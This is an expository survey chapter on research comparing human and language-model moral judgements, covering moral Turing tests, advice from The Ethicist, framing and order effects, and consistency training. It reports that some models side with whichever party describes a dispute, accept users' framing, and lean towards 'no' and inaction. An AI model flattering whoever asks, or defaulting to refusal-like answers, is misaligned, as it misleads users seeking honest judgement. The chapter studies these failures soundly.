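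The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Under its proposal, a robot like Arkin's could not fire on enemy soldiers even if a trial had shown that it made fewer mistakes than human troops.

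## Blind comparisons of moral answers by people and language models

Written moral answers by people and machines are easier to compare than their conduct on a battlefield. Researchers show readers one answer by a person and one by a language model, without saying who wrote each, and ask which is better.

### Indistinguishable or preferred

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which people question a computer in writing, and the computer passes if they can't tell it from a human. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser adapted the test to ethics in 2000. In their moral Turing test, a judge reads what a person and a machine say about moral questions, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which.

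Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, explain that a machine could fail the Moral Turing Test by giving better answers than people, because the judge would recognise it by the quality of its answers. Allen, Varner and Zinser therefore also proposed a comparative version, in which the judge says whose answers are more moral. The machine passes if it does at least as well as the human.

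A machine could pass the original test without improving on anyone, by copying ordinary people perfectly, including the excuses they make for their friends. If it gave wiser answers in a recognisable style, it would fail that test but pass the comparative one. The comparative test still relies on the judge's opinion of what is moral, however, and it can miss rare disasters. Suppose a machine gives better advice than a person in 95 of 100 cases, and in the other five tells a parent to stop a diabetic child's insulin. It would easily win on a count of the judge's preferences, even though nobody should let it advise parents.

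### GPT-4 and the philosophy students

Aharoni and colleagues believed that nobody had systematically run either test before. They took ten short descriptions of behaviour from Aharoni's earlier research on psychopathic prisoners. Five were moral wrongs, such as a robbery at gunpoint, and five broke only a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. The researchers asked 68 students on an introductory philosophy course to explain why each act was or wasn't wrong, then chose the best answer to each. They put the same questions to OpenAI's GPT-4, with a limit of 600 characters because its earlier answers had been much longer than the students', and kept its first attempt. GPT-4's final answers averaged 405 characters and the students' averaged 324.

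A sample of 286 American adults then compared the answers in pairs. Only seven guessed that a machine had written any of them. The participants rated GPT-4's answers as more intelligent, rational, fair, virtuous and trustworthy, and agreed with them more often. Their ratings of compassion, emotion and bias showed no reliable difference.

Aharoni and colleagues report a large effect (r = 0.64), but this number mostly reflects how consistently participants leaned towards GPT-4, and their average preference was only moderate. Agreement averaged 2.1 on a scale where 0 means no preference and 10 means choosing GPT-4 in all ten pairs. A participant who agreed more with GPT-4 in six pairs and with the student in four would score 2.

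The researchers next revealed that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair and asked participants to identify it. About 80 per cent of participants were right more than half the time, so GPT-4 failed the original test, although it had passed the comparative one. When asked how the answers differed, participants most often mentioned word choice and length.

In the robbery case, the student wrote that the robber "hurt an innocent man" and had bad intentions from the beginning. GPT-4 wrote that he had violated the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy" and added to a cycle of addiction and harm. Both condemned the robbery for much the same reasons, but GPT-4 sounded more like a textbook. Armed robbery is obviously wrong, so people comparing these answers were mainly judging how well each one explained why. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority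 of LLMs* (2025), attributes the preference for GPT-4's answers to their style.

Aharoni and colleagues don't conclude that GPT-4 has moral intelligence. They point out that criminal psychopaths can also tell moral wrongs from conventional ones, and they worry that people will accept bad advice from a source that sounds so good.

### The newspaper ethicist

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared models first with ordinary people and then with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, raters in the first comparison thought the model's explanations more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than other people's, though the differences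 were small. In the second, 900 people rated advice by Appiah and by OpenAI's GPT-4o on 50 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice higher on almost every measure except nuance, where there was no reliable difference.

According to a preprint of the study quoted in Scientific American, language models have "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning". The magazine also reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus advised treating such findings skeptically. One reason for caution is that the raters were members of the public, who might miss a subtle mistake. Another is that GPT-4o may have seen some of the columns in training.

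Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, tried to address both problems. They used 20 dilemmas that the newspaper had published after GPT-4's release in March 2023, and they showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies so that its style would resemble his. Their participants were 100 people recruited online, 69 business students, and a panel of academics and clergy who work on ethics.

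Participants who rated one piece of advice at a time found Appiah's and GPT-4's about equally useful. The difference was 0.11 points on a seven-point scale, which could easily be due to chance. Other participants, who saw both pieces of advice side by side, chose GPT-4's 57 per cent of the time. People recruited online chose it 59.6 per cent of the time, experts 55.5 per cent and business students 51.3 per cent. Only 11 experts compared the advice side by side, so the true figure for experts could plausibly be anywhere from about 34 to 75 per cent. The study therefore doesn't show that experts prefer GPT-4's advice, or that they think it is as good as Appiah's.

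Usefulness is also a doubtful standard for moral advice. A woman who has found an expensive ring and hopes to keep it may find an answer very useful because it explains why keeping it is acceptable.

### When people think a machine wrote it

Meincke and colleagues then randomly divided 642 people into three groups. One group saw only the dilemmas and chose advice from a human expert over advice from an AI such as ChatGPT 72.6 per cent of the time. A second group read both pieces of advice with labels showing who had written them, and chose the human's 53.2 per cent of the time. The third group read the advice without labels and chose the human's 46.3 per cent of the time.

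The researchers conclude that people become less averse to a machine's advice once they see how good it is. That may be true, but the first group was asked whom they would prefer to hear from, while the others were asked which advice was more useful to the person who wrote in. Someone can think ChatGPT wrote the more useful advice and still prefer to talk to a human. The effect of the labels is easier to interpret because both groups who read the advice answered the same question. Knowing the source moved about seven choices in 100 towards the human.

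In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) studied how people judge moral answers without being told who wrote them. They collected answers from 30 people and two early OpenAI models, davinci-002 and davinci-003, to 60 scenarios from Greene's research, including the switch and footbridge cases. Another 230 people read a selection of the answers, guessed whether a person or a model had written each one, and said whether they agreed with it. They guessed correctly 64 per cent of the time when the human answers were mixed with davinci-002's, and 71 per cent with davinci-003's.

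In cases like the footbridge, participants agreed more with the models than with people, although the difference was reliable only for davinci-003. In scenarios with no moral content, they agreed more with people. But Garcia and colleagues also found that in every type of scenario, participants agreed less with answers they thought a machine had written, whoever had actually written them.

Garcia and colleagues call this an anti-AI bias. But nobody assigned these beliefs at random, and the disagreement may have come first. Someone who finds an answer heartless may disagree with it and then decide that a machine wrote it. The wording of the answers gives this some support. Participants tended to disagree with justifications that used words such as "lives" and "save". When the researchers had disguised the model's style, participants also took such words as signs of a machine. (The models were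 no more utilitarian than the human respondents.) The seven-point effect that Meincke and colleagues found is therefore better evidence of what knowing the source does by itself.

To disguise the style, Garcia and colleagues had GPT-3.5 shorten davinci-002's answers and add typing errors. Correct guesses fell below 60 per cent, and participants no longer preferred the model's answers in cases like the footbridge. This may mean that they had liked the polished style, but the evidence is weak, because a shorter answer may also contain fewer reasons, and the clear preference had been for davinci-003, whose answers the researchers didn't disguise. Davinci-002 and davinci-003 both date from 2022. The study appeared in August 2026, but *The Moral Turing Test*, a 2024 preprint, had already described the work.

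### Relevant facts among irrelevant ones

Someone who writes to The Ethicist has usually worked out what the moral problem is and left out whatever doesn't bear on it. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, reviewed 69 papers that evaluate the ethics of language models. Almost all of them also used cases in which someone had already picked out the morally relevant facts. Only one made the model find these facts in a raw stream of information, and three tested whether a model could tell that it needed to know more.

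Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, therefore tested whether models notice what matters. They began with 12 vignettes, or short written cases, from four published collections. Six models and a group of people recruited online each did five things:

1. They listed the morally relevant features of the case.
2. They gave each feature a weight, with the weights adding up to 100.
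3. They explained why each feature mattered.
4. They combined these reasons into an overall judgement.
5. They said what further information they would want.

The researchers chose the best human answer to each vignette, so the models' answers weren't compared with an average person's. Then 590 assessors compared answers in pairs and said which did better at each task. The questions referred to both writers only as "participants".

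Kilov and colleagues turned these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that can also rank chess players from the results of their games. They set the score of the human answers to 0. A model with a score of β should then beat the human answer with a probability of

1 / (1 + e^−β).

GPT-4o scored 0.33 for listing the relevant features, which implies that assessors would prefer its list about 58 per cent of the time. GPT-4o did reliably better than the humans at four of the five tasks, and no model did reliably worse than the humans at any of them.

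Kilov and colleagues saw two problems with this result. The published vignettes might have been in the models' training data, and they made the moral problems easy to find by using words such as "steal" and "lie" and leaving out irrelevant details such as the weather. If a vignette says that a nurse stole painkillers from a dying patient, the moral problem is obvious. It is harder to find in a page about the nurse's shift that mentions a new coffee machine, a cabinet that is two tablets short at the evening count, and a patient who keeps asking whether it's time for his next dose.

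For a further experiment, the researchers took 30 stories from an unpublished collection of 351 and had GPT-4o rewrite them to remove morally loaded words and surround the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. A specialist in moral philosophy picked the best 12. The same six models, 22 new members of the public and 12 professional philosophers responded to these stories. The researchers again selected the best human answers, and 586 new assessors compared them with the models' answers. The table shows the share of comparisons that each respondent should win against the public's answers, calculated from the scores for listing relevant features.

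| Respondent | Published vignettes | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No reliable difference |
| OpenAI o1 | 56% | No reliable difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No reliable difference | 45% |
| Philosophers | Did not take part | No reliable difference |

Claude and Gemini also did reliably worse than the public at weighting the features they had listed. None of the models differed reliably from the public in giving reasons or drawing a conclusion. Gemini did better at saying what further information would help. That may show appropriate caution, or it may show that Gemini missed the importance of the facts it already had.

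A preference for fluent writing doesn't easily explain why several models fell behind, since they presumably wrote as fluently about the new scenarios as about the old ones. The irrelevant details are one possible explanation, but the new scenarios were also unfamiliar to the models, and the human answers came from different people. Each model's score depends on how good those 12 human answers were, so a better set would have lowered all the models' scores. Most assessors lived in North America for the published vignettes and in Britain for the new scenarios. GPT-4o may also have been better at ignoring irrelevant details that it had added itself. An experiment could better isolate the effect of irrelevant details by presenting the same new case with and without them.

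The philosophers' answers did no better than the public's on any of the five tasks. Kilov and colleagues had expected them to do better, and suggest that ordinary people reasoned as well as professionals about these cases. Perhaps the philosophers' answers were better, but the assessors couldn't tell. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because the assessors' preferences were its only measure of quality.

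By contrast, Kozminski University's *Does AI have a "better conscience" than we do?* describes work by Alina Landowska and Maciej Skórski suggesting that models are often more sensitive than people to signs of harm, injustice or abuse of power in a text. But harsh rhetoric often contains openly moral wording, which Kilov and colleagues deliberately removed. A model could be very good at detecting words like "traitor" and still overlook a moral problem that the wording doesn't signal, such as the missing tablets.

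The newest model in these blind comparisons is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Kilov and colleagues published their paper in conference proceedings in July 2026, with the same findings. No one seems to have published a repeat with models from 2026, so it's unclear whether current models would still fall behind on the new scenarios.

### What raters can and cannot detect

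Assessors agree less than the reported figures suggest. In the experiments by Kilov and colleagues, an average of 72 to 73 per cent of the assessors who judged a pair chose the more popular answer. But if eight people each chose between two answers by tossing a coin, an average of about 64 per cent would choose the more popular one. The assessors agreed more than chance would predict, but they often disagreed about which answer was better.

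Raters can easily see that an answer is clear, well organised and free of mistakes. These qualities improve advice, but they are also what language models do best. Kasat, Singh and colleagues ask in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* whether models reason morally or merely sound as if they do. Longer answers may also have an advantage because they have room for more considerations, but Garcia and colleagues found that length affected whether people thought an answer was human and did not directly predict whether they agreed with it. Kilov and colleagues suggest having a model rewrite the human answers, or people rewrite the model's, so that every answer has the same style.

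Raters can also mistake their agreement with an answer for a judgement of its quality. Hiding who wrote the answer doesn't correct a prejudice that the raters share. If most raters thought, like the judge in the factory case, that left-handed people's interests don't count, they would rate an answer that ignored those interests as fair and sensible.

Omissions are harder to detect. For example, a woman might ask two advisers whether to tell her brother that his wife is having an affair. One writes 200 elegant words about honesty and loyalty, and the other asks in one clumsy sentence whether the brother has ever been violent. A rater who sees only the elegant answer may never think of violence, but a rater who sees both may notice the omission. Pairing answers therefore helps only if one of them contains the consideration that the other missed.

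Researchers could check this more directly by planting a fact that nearly everyone would consider decisive, such as the brother's earlier conviction for assault, and counting how many answers mention it. High ratings are evidence only of moral performance, and they don't show whether a model's verdict would change if the question were worded differently.

### Trusting a machine to decide

People may accept advice from a machine and still not want it to make the decision. Bigman and Gray tested this in nine studies in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), before chatbots were in wide use. (Kurt Gray later worked on the comparison between GPT-4o and Appiah.) They described a decision, said that either a human or a computer would make it, and asked how acceptable that was on a scale from 1 to 5.

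| Decision | Human decides | Computer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to grant a prisoner parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery, after which a child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Drone strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |

The difference for driving was very large (d = 1.60). In the surgery and drone cases, the human and the computer made the same choice with the same result, and participants still preferred the human, even when the decision turned out well. This suggests that the preference did not come simply from expecting computers to make worse choices.

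Bigman and Gray think people are averse to machines making moral decisions partly because they see machines as lacking a full mind. Participants thought the computers had a limited ability to think and plan, and almost no ability to feel. These ratings statistically accounted for much of the aversion. The description in the surgery study said that the computer was "totally lacking in emotional compassion", which may have given participants the idea. When the researchers left this out of the drone case, participants still rated the computer much less acceptable than the officer, at 1.65 compared with 2.77.

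Describing the machine as more able to feel did not reduce the aversion. Emphasising its expertise helped when the advantage was very obvious, and so did letting the machine advise while a human made the final decision. According to *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, some scholars would limit its role further. They want it to question people about their assumptions and help them reason for themselves, not to act as a moral authority.

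The 2018 participants judged imaginary computers from a few lines of description. People who have since asked a chatbot for advice may feel differently, but Meincke and colleagues asked only about advice, so their results can't show whether they do. Someone who likes GPT-4's reply to a letter in the newspaper may still not want the model to decide parole cases.

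## Whether language models give the same verdict when the wording changes

Researchers test a language model's consistency by asking it the same question again with the options reordered or renamed, or with the situation described from another side, and counting how many verdicts change. People who expect machines to reason better than humans about morality usually expect them to be more consistent too, and humans are not very consistent.

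### Two hundred people saved, four hundred dead

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known test of whether wording changes people's choices. They asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people if nobody acted, and to choose between two programmes against it. They described the outcomes to one group as lives saved and the same outcomes to another group as lives lost.

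| Wording | Certain programme | Risky programme | Share choosing the certain programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | Saves 200 people | Saves all 600 with a probability of 1/3, otherwise nobody | 72% |
| Lives lost | 400 people die | Nobody dies with a probability of 1/3, otherwise all 600 | 22% |

The two rows describe the same programmes. Every programme also saves 200 people on average, so an impartial calculation doesn't favour either, and there is no right answer for the students to miss. The only fault the experiment can show is that their choice depended on the wording. (Yudkowsky's choice between 400 certain lives and a gamble on 500 is a variant in which the gamble is better on average.)

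Some psychologists doubt that being swayed by wording is a fault. David Mandel (2014) found that many people read "200 people" as "at least 200", which makes the certain programme better in one row than in the other. When he wrote "exactly 200", the effect disappeared. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, make a related point about medicine. Most people prefer a treatment with a 90 per cent survival rate to one with a 10 per cent mortality rate, although the two rates are equivalent. But a doctor may choose the hopeful or the gloomy description with the alternative treatments in mind, so the patient can learn something from her wording.

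Training in ethics doesn't seem to do much to reduce the effect of order on moral judgments. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave pairs of cases, including the switch and the footbridge, to several hundred professional philosophers and to people without that training. Those who read the footbridge case first were more likely to judge the two cases alike. The order affected the philosophers at least as much as everyone else. It also affected whether they later endorsed the doctrine of double effect, the principle that it is worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect.

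Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried again in 2015 and included a version of the disease problem. They made some participants wait before answering and told them to think about how they would respond if the case were worded differently. This did not reduce the effects of order or wording, even among ethics specialists and philosophers who said they already had a stable view.

Before counting a changed verdict as an error, we have to decide whether the two cases differ only in wording. Garcia and colleagues report that two early OpenAI models, like people, accepted sacrifices more readily in cases like the switch than in cases like the footbridge, which they call a framing effect. But someone who thinks pushing a man to his death is worse than turning a trolley would say the models had answered two different questions. Changing the order or names of the options is a safer test, because no moral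 theory gives weight to either.

### A preference for inaction, and for "no"

Omission bias is the tendency to treat harm from acting as worse than equal or greater harm from doing nothing. In 1990 Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron found it in decisions about vaccines. Many people would not give a child a vaccine that could be fatal, even if the disease was more likely to kill the child.

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) examines whether language models share this tendency. According to an earlier version, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, the researchers compared GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. Some prompts asked the model for advice and others told it to answer as a research participant would. In dilemmas where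 a person could serve either herself or the group, the models were more altruistic than people, though a model gives up nothing by being generous. In the others, where a rule conflicted with the better overall result, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did.

In a further study, with 490 people, Cheung and colleagues rephrased the questions so that choosing the same physical act sometimes meant answering "yes" and sometimes "no". The wording made no systematic difference to people, but every model except GPT-4o leaned towards "no".

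A model's tendency to answer "no" can look like a preference for inaction unless the question is asked in both forms. Suppose a daughter asks a model whether she should have her father's ventilator switched off, and it answers "no" 80 per cent of the time. When she asks instead whether she should keep the ventilator running, it answers "no" 50 per cent of the time. It therefore favours switching off in 20 per cent of its answers to the first question and 50 per cent of its answers to the second. The average, 35 per cent, estimates how willing it is to recommend switching off, and the 15-point deviation in each direction comes from the form of the question. A researcher who asked only the first question would overestimate the model's preference for inaction.

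The bias towards "no" is stronger evidence against the models than the bias towards inaction. Nobody thinks a patient should live or die according to whether his daughter says "switch off" or "keep running", so the bias towards "no" is a failure of consistency. But many philosophers hold that killing is worse than letting die, and on their view a strong reluctance to act may sometimes be correct. Dentella and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car that stays on course and hits three pedestrians when it could have swerved and hit one. They point out that neither choice is neutral, so an engineer who removes the car's bias towards inaction has taken a moral position. Removing the bias towards "no" does not seem to require taking one.

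Cheung and colleagues later found the same biases in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. They compared models with and without the additional training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, and concluded that the biases probably come from that training. This seems plausible, because someone rating a chatbot's answers may be more alarmed by bad advice to act than by bad advice to wait, and may reward a cautious "no" for the same reason. Raiyan similarly suspected that preference training strengthens the identifiable victim effect. If Cheung and colleagues are right, developers are adding inconsistencies that the human participants didn't have.

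However, the human participants were consistent only about "yes" and "no", and they also showed omission bias. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that the AI biases appeared across different models, ways of prompting and types of dilemma. Maier advised readers, "Do not uncritically rely on advice from large language models."

### "Case 1" or "(A)"

The Moral Machine is an online survey that asked people around the world whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Kazuhiro Takemoto put similar questions to language models and reported in 2024 that they largely shared human preferences, such as saving humans over pets. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated part of his work and found that his program had not distributed the options evenly between the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2". Choosing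 Case 1 meant preferring the larger group in about three-quarters of the scenarios that compared a larger group with a smaller one, and preferring the pets in about three-quarters of those that compared humans with pets. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore have appeared to favour larger groups over smaller ones and pets over humans.

Oh and Demberg generated a balanced set of 50,000 scenarios and gave them, in 16 versions, to four freely available models. To make the versions, they swapped the labels or the cases, changed punctuation, turned an instruction into a question, and replaced "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". They also wrote clear cases in which people died under one option and nobody died under the other. In the table, the figure after each model's name is its size in billions of adjustable numbers.

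| Model | Answers that changed with the labels "(A)" and "(B)" | Dilemmas with the same answer in all 16 versions | Clear cases with the right answer in all 16 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7) | 53% | 0% | 4% |
| Mistral (7) | 38% | 0.01% | 27% |
| Llama 3 (8) | 36% | 1.3% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 (70) | 20% | 12.6% | 65% |

Llama 2's answers to the dilemmas were no more stable than coin tosses, which disagree half the time. The largest model did much better on the clear cases, answering correctly 99 per cent of the time with the ordinary labels and 94 per cent with the letters. This suggests that it understood the task and that the difficulty lay in the dilemmas themselves.

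The figures for all 16 versions exaggerate the effect of wording, because the models ran at a temperature that left some randomness in every answer. A model that gave its favoured answer 88 per cent of the time, whatever the wording, would give 16 identical answers in only about 13 per cent of dilemmas (0.88¹⁶ ≈ 0.13), which is roughly what Llama 3.1 did. Oh and Demberg don't report how often an answer changed when they ran the same prompt twice, but their smallest alterations give a rough idea. Using a different separator between the instruction and the cases changed about 11 per cent of Llama 3.1's answers. New labels changed nearly twice as many, so at least some of the labels' effect is real.

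Barabadi and colleagues distinguish a preference for an option's position from a preference for its label. Swapping the two labels changed 10 per cent of Mistral's answers, while swapping the cases changed 78 per cent. Oh and Demberg attribute this to a preference for one label. But if a changed answer means choosing the other group of people, a preference for one position fits better, because a model that always took whichever case came first would choose the same people after the labels were swapped and the other people after the cases were swapped.

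Instability matters more for some questions than for others. Oh and Demberg selected scenarios in which the two groups differed in only one respect, and counted how often Llama 3.1's choice changed across three versions. It changed in 16 per cent of choices between humans and pets, 22 per cent of choices between more and fewer people, and 70 per cent of choices between men and women, close to the 75 per cent expected from coin tosses. But someone who thinks that a pedestrian's sex shouldn't matter has no verdict to be consistent about, and might well toss a coin, as Taurek would for David and the five. The 22 per cent is more worrying, since a model that saves the larger group only under some labels can't be following any view about numbers.

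Oh and Demberg conclude that the models can't reason about moral dilemmas and should ideally decline to choose. But they asked for one-word answers, which left the models no room for a chain of thought, and all four models date from 2023 or 2024. Later models may be more consistent, though the reversals Raiyan found in 2026 give some reason to doubt this.

### Contradictory reasons in uniform language

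Two preprints from 2026 seem to disagree about whether models are too inconsistent or too consistent. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, in *Incoherent by Design?*, report contradictions in up to 78 per cent of comparisons. Kasat and colleagues report "near-robotic" consistency across different dilemmas. Neither group counted how often a verdict changed.

Nokhiz and colleagues wrote four scenarios. In one, a woman with dementia wakes every morning asking for her husband, who died five years ago, and her child tells her he is at the shop. For each scenario they wrote nine questions, three each in the spirit of deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics, which judges acts by the character they express. Three small models answered all 36 questions. The researchers used Google's Gemini to help translate each answer into modal logic, a formal language that can express what is necessary,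 permitted or obligatory. They then looked for contradictions among the answers to the three questions in each set.

The 78 per cent figure comes from the deontological questions about the woman with dementia, where the researchers found contradictions in seven of nine pairs of answers. Across the whole study, the tables imply 19 contradictions in 108 pairs, or about 18 per cent. Two-thirds of the combinations of model, scenario and theory had none.

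Some of the contradictions are also hard to recognise. Llama answered one question about the woman by saying that the right choice depends on motives and consequences, and another by saying that it depends on weighing honesty against her need for protection, with the long-term consequences in mind. Nokhiz and colleagues count this as a conflict because one answer describes what the choice depends on and the other states an obligation. Most readers would think the two answers mean nearly the same thing, and both are sympathetic to the lie.

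The questions in a set were not always equivalent either. In one question about library funding, money for small rural branches would do more good than money for busy ones. In another, dividing the money evenly would reduce total library use. A utilitarian should answer these differently because the stated consequences differ. The contradictions therefore include both real incoherence and reasonable responses to new information.

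Kasat and colleagues instead measured the kind of justification a model gives. They used Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from fear of punishment (stage 1) through respect for law and social order (stage 4) to universal principles (stage 6). Thirteen models answered six dilemmas, including the trolley problem and a case about a broken promise, and other language models assigned each answer to a stage. About 86 per cent of the answers were rated stage 5 or 6, compared with roughly 20 per cent for people. The average stage varied little between dilemmas, from 5.28 for a case about stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem.

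Kasat and colleagues infer that the models have learned the language of mature moral reasoning without learning to reason that way, because a system that gives identical outputs to different problems isn't thinking about them. But the outputs were identical only in the stage of moral reasoning they were scored at. A lawyer who appeals to human rights in every case can still argue for different results, and for good reasons. The scoring models may also have treated any mention of dignity or universal rights as a sign of a high stage.

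They also found that some models, such as GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, gave stage 5 or 6 justifications for actions typical of stage 3 or 4. Kohlberg assigned stages by how people reasoned and thought that people at the same stage could disagree about what to do, so this mismatch isn't necessarily a serious inconsistency.

Both results can be true of the same model. Suppose it advises lying to the woman with dementia however anyone words the question. In one answer it explains that honesty is never an absolute duty, and in another that honesty is absolute but doesn't apply to people who can't remember. Both answers dwell on dignity. The model's verdict is consistent and its language belongs to the same stage every time, but its reasons contradict each other. Of these, only the stable verdict is what people usually mean when they say that machines would be more consistent than we are. We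 can't tell whether the uniform language is a merit or a fault without checking whether the verdicts follow the facts of each case.

### Training a model to argue well

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), three researchers at Google DeepMind, tested whether a model that argues better also judges better. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, they trained Gemma-4 4B, a small model, on dilemmas from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. A larger Gemma model extracted 185 conflicts between two duties from the novels. A logic program then checked that a person could fulfil either duty but not both, and 156 dilemmas passed. The researchers combined each dilemma with each of five ethical theories to make 780 prompts.

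For every prompt the training went through these steps:

1. The model wrote eight answers that argued from the assigned theory.
2. The same model compared every pair of answers and chose the better argument, considering logic, persuasiveness and response to objections. It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed, which made 56 judgements. If its choice changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie.
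3. A statistical formula turned the wins, losses and ties into a strength s for each answer.
4. The program subtracted a penalty for length and compared each answer with the other seven.
5. It adjusted the model to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

In the fourth step, the reward r and the advantage A of an answer are

r = s − 0.3z and A = r − (average r of the other seven answers),

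where z is the number of standard deviations by which the answer is longer than the group's average. Suppose an answer has a strength of 1 and is one standard deviation longer than average, so that its reward is 0.7. If the other seven average 0.1, its advantage is 0.6, and the training makes answers like it more likely. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the answer reaches the right verdict. A strong Kantian argument for keeping a promise and a strong utilitarian argument for breaking it could both earn a high reward.

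The model was a reasonable judge of arguments before the training. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested it on 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had rated. When it chose the same argument regardless of which came first, it agreed with people 78.5 per cent of the time, and 93.3 per cent when people clearly preferred one argument.

After training, the model's answers contained more "must" and "should", fewer concessions and fewer sentences with "because". The researchers then tested the model on questions it hadn't trained on. They also gave the untrained model four worked examples in the prompt, chosen to show the behaviour they wanted.

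| Test | Before training | After training | Untrained, with four chosen examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options are reversed | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Advice is hedged or indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Sides with the narrator in both versions of a dispute | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | Not tested |

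The top row uses 680 dilemmas without an obvious answer. Training taught the model to commit to an option, and it also more than halved the share of verdicts that changed with the order of the options, although the model was not rewarded for stable verdicts on such questions.

The row about narrators uses posts from people asking for advice about everyday conflicts. Suppose two flatmates quarrel over an unpaid bill, and each writes to the model separately. If both get a reply saying they are in the right, the verdict favours whoever is writing. Before training, the model gave verdicts in favour of both narrators in 45.3 per cent of disputes, and training hardly changed that figure.

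De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues treat siding with the narrator as a problem of validity (whether a judgement is sound) rather than consistency. But it is also inconsistent in the ordinary sense, because the model gives incompatible verdicts on the same quarrel depending on who describes it. The training made the model's verdicts more consistent when the options changed places, but not when the narrator changed. Consistency between narrators matters more to someone who wants an honest opinion about a quarrel, because she can easily reorder two options herself but seldom knows how the other person would tell the story.

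After training, the model was more consistent on dilemmas but less consistent on the closely related task of judging arguments. Its choice between two arguments depended on their order in 38.5 per cent of pairs, up from 29.9 per cent before training.

The fall in accuracy on fables, from 56.5 to 53.4 per cent, is probably not due to chance in the choice of fables, but it is weaker evidence of worse moral judgement than it sounds. Picking the moral of each story from five options tests whether a model understands the story, and someone can understand a fable and still think its lesson is wrong. The increase in accepting the user's framing bears more directly on moral advice. A man who asks how to make his wife apologise may need to hear that he should apologise himself, and a model that accepts his framing won't tell him. The size of this increase is uncertain because the trained model scored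 its own answers. When a larger Gemma model did the scoring, it flagged the fault in the untrained model's answers about ten times as often as the original scoring had. Both sets of scores showed an increase after training.

The experiment is also small. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained one model of one size and ran each version of the training once, so another run might give somewhat different results. In one variant of the method, they used invented dilemmas instead of ones from novels, and in another they let the training alter the chain of thought directly. Both variants reduced the effect of order about as much as the original method did, and both produced models that sided with the narrator more often than the original method's model, by 4.6 and 3.7 percentage points. No one asked people whether the trained model's arguments were better.

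Even so, the results show why machines would not necessarily judge better by being more consistent. If one of two options is right, a model that changes its verdict when the options are reversed must be wrong one of the two times. A model that does this in 14.3 per cent of cases is therefore wrong in at least 7.15 per cent of its verdicts, and one that does it in 6.6 per cent of cases is wrong in at least 3.3 per cent. Greater consistency lowers this minimum, but the model can still make as many errors as before, or more, if it makes the same mistake every time, like the judge in the factory case.

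Consistency can still be a sign of ability. On the 15,000 pairs of arguments, the larger Gemma model failed to settle on a choice in 10.7 per cent of pairs, compared with 33.5 per cent for the small one. When they did settle, they agreed with people about equally often (80.4 and 78.5 per cent), so the larger model agreed with people on about 72 per cent of all pairs and the small one on about 52 per cent. But a simple change to the prompt can also make a model more consistent. When De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues added four random examples to the small model's prompt, its verdicts changed with the order in only 4.3 per cent of dilemmas, fewer than after the training. But it also accepted the user's framing in 81.4 per cent of posts with those examples.

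## Right answers without integrity, understanding or care

Some philosophers would object to a machine making moral judgments even if its verdicts were always correct and never changed with the wording of the question, because they think morality requires more than correct verdicts. The British philosopher Bernard Williams (1929–2003) made the best-known objections of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams*, he thought ethical life was too untidy for any systematic theory to capture. He was writing about utilitarians, not machines, but a robot that followed Gips's formula would reason as they do.

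### George and Jim

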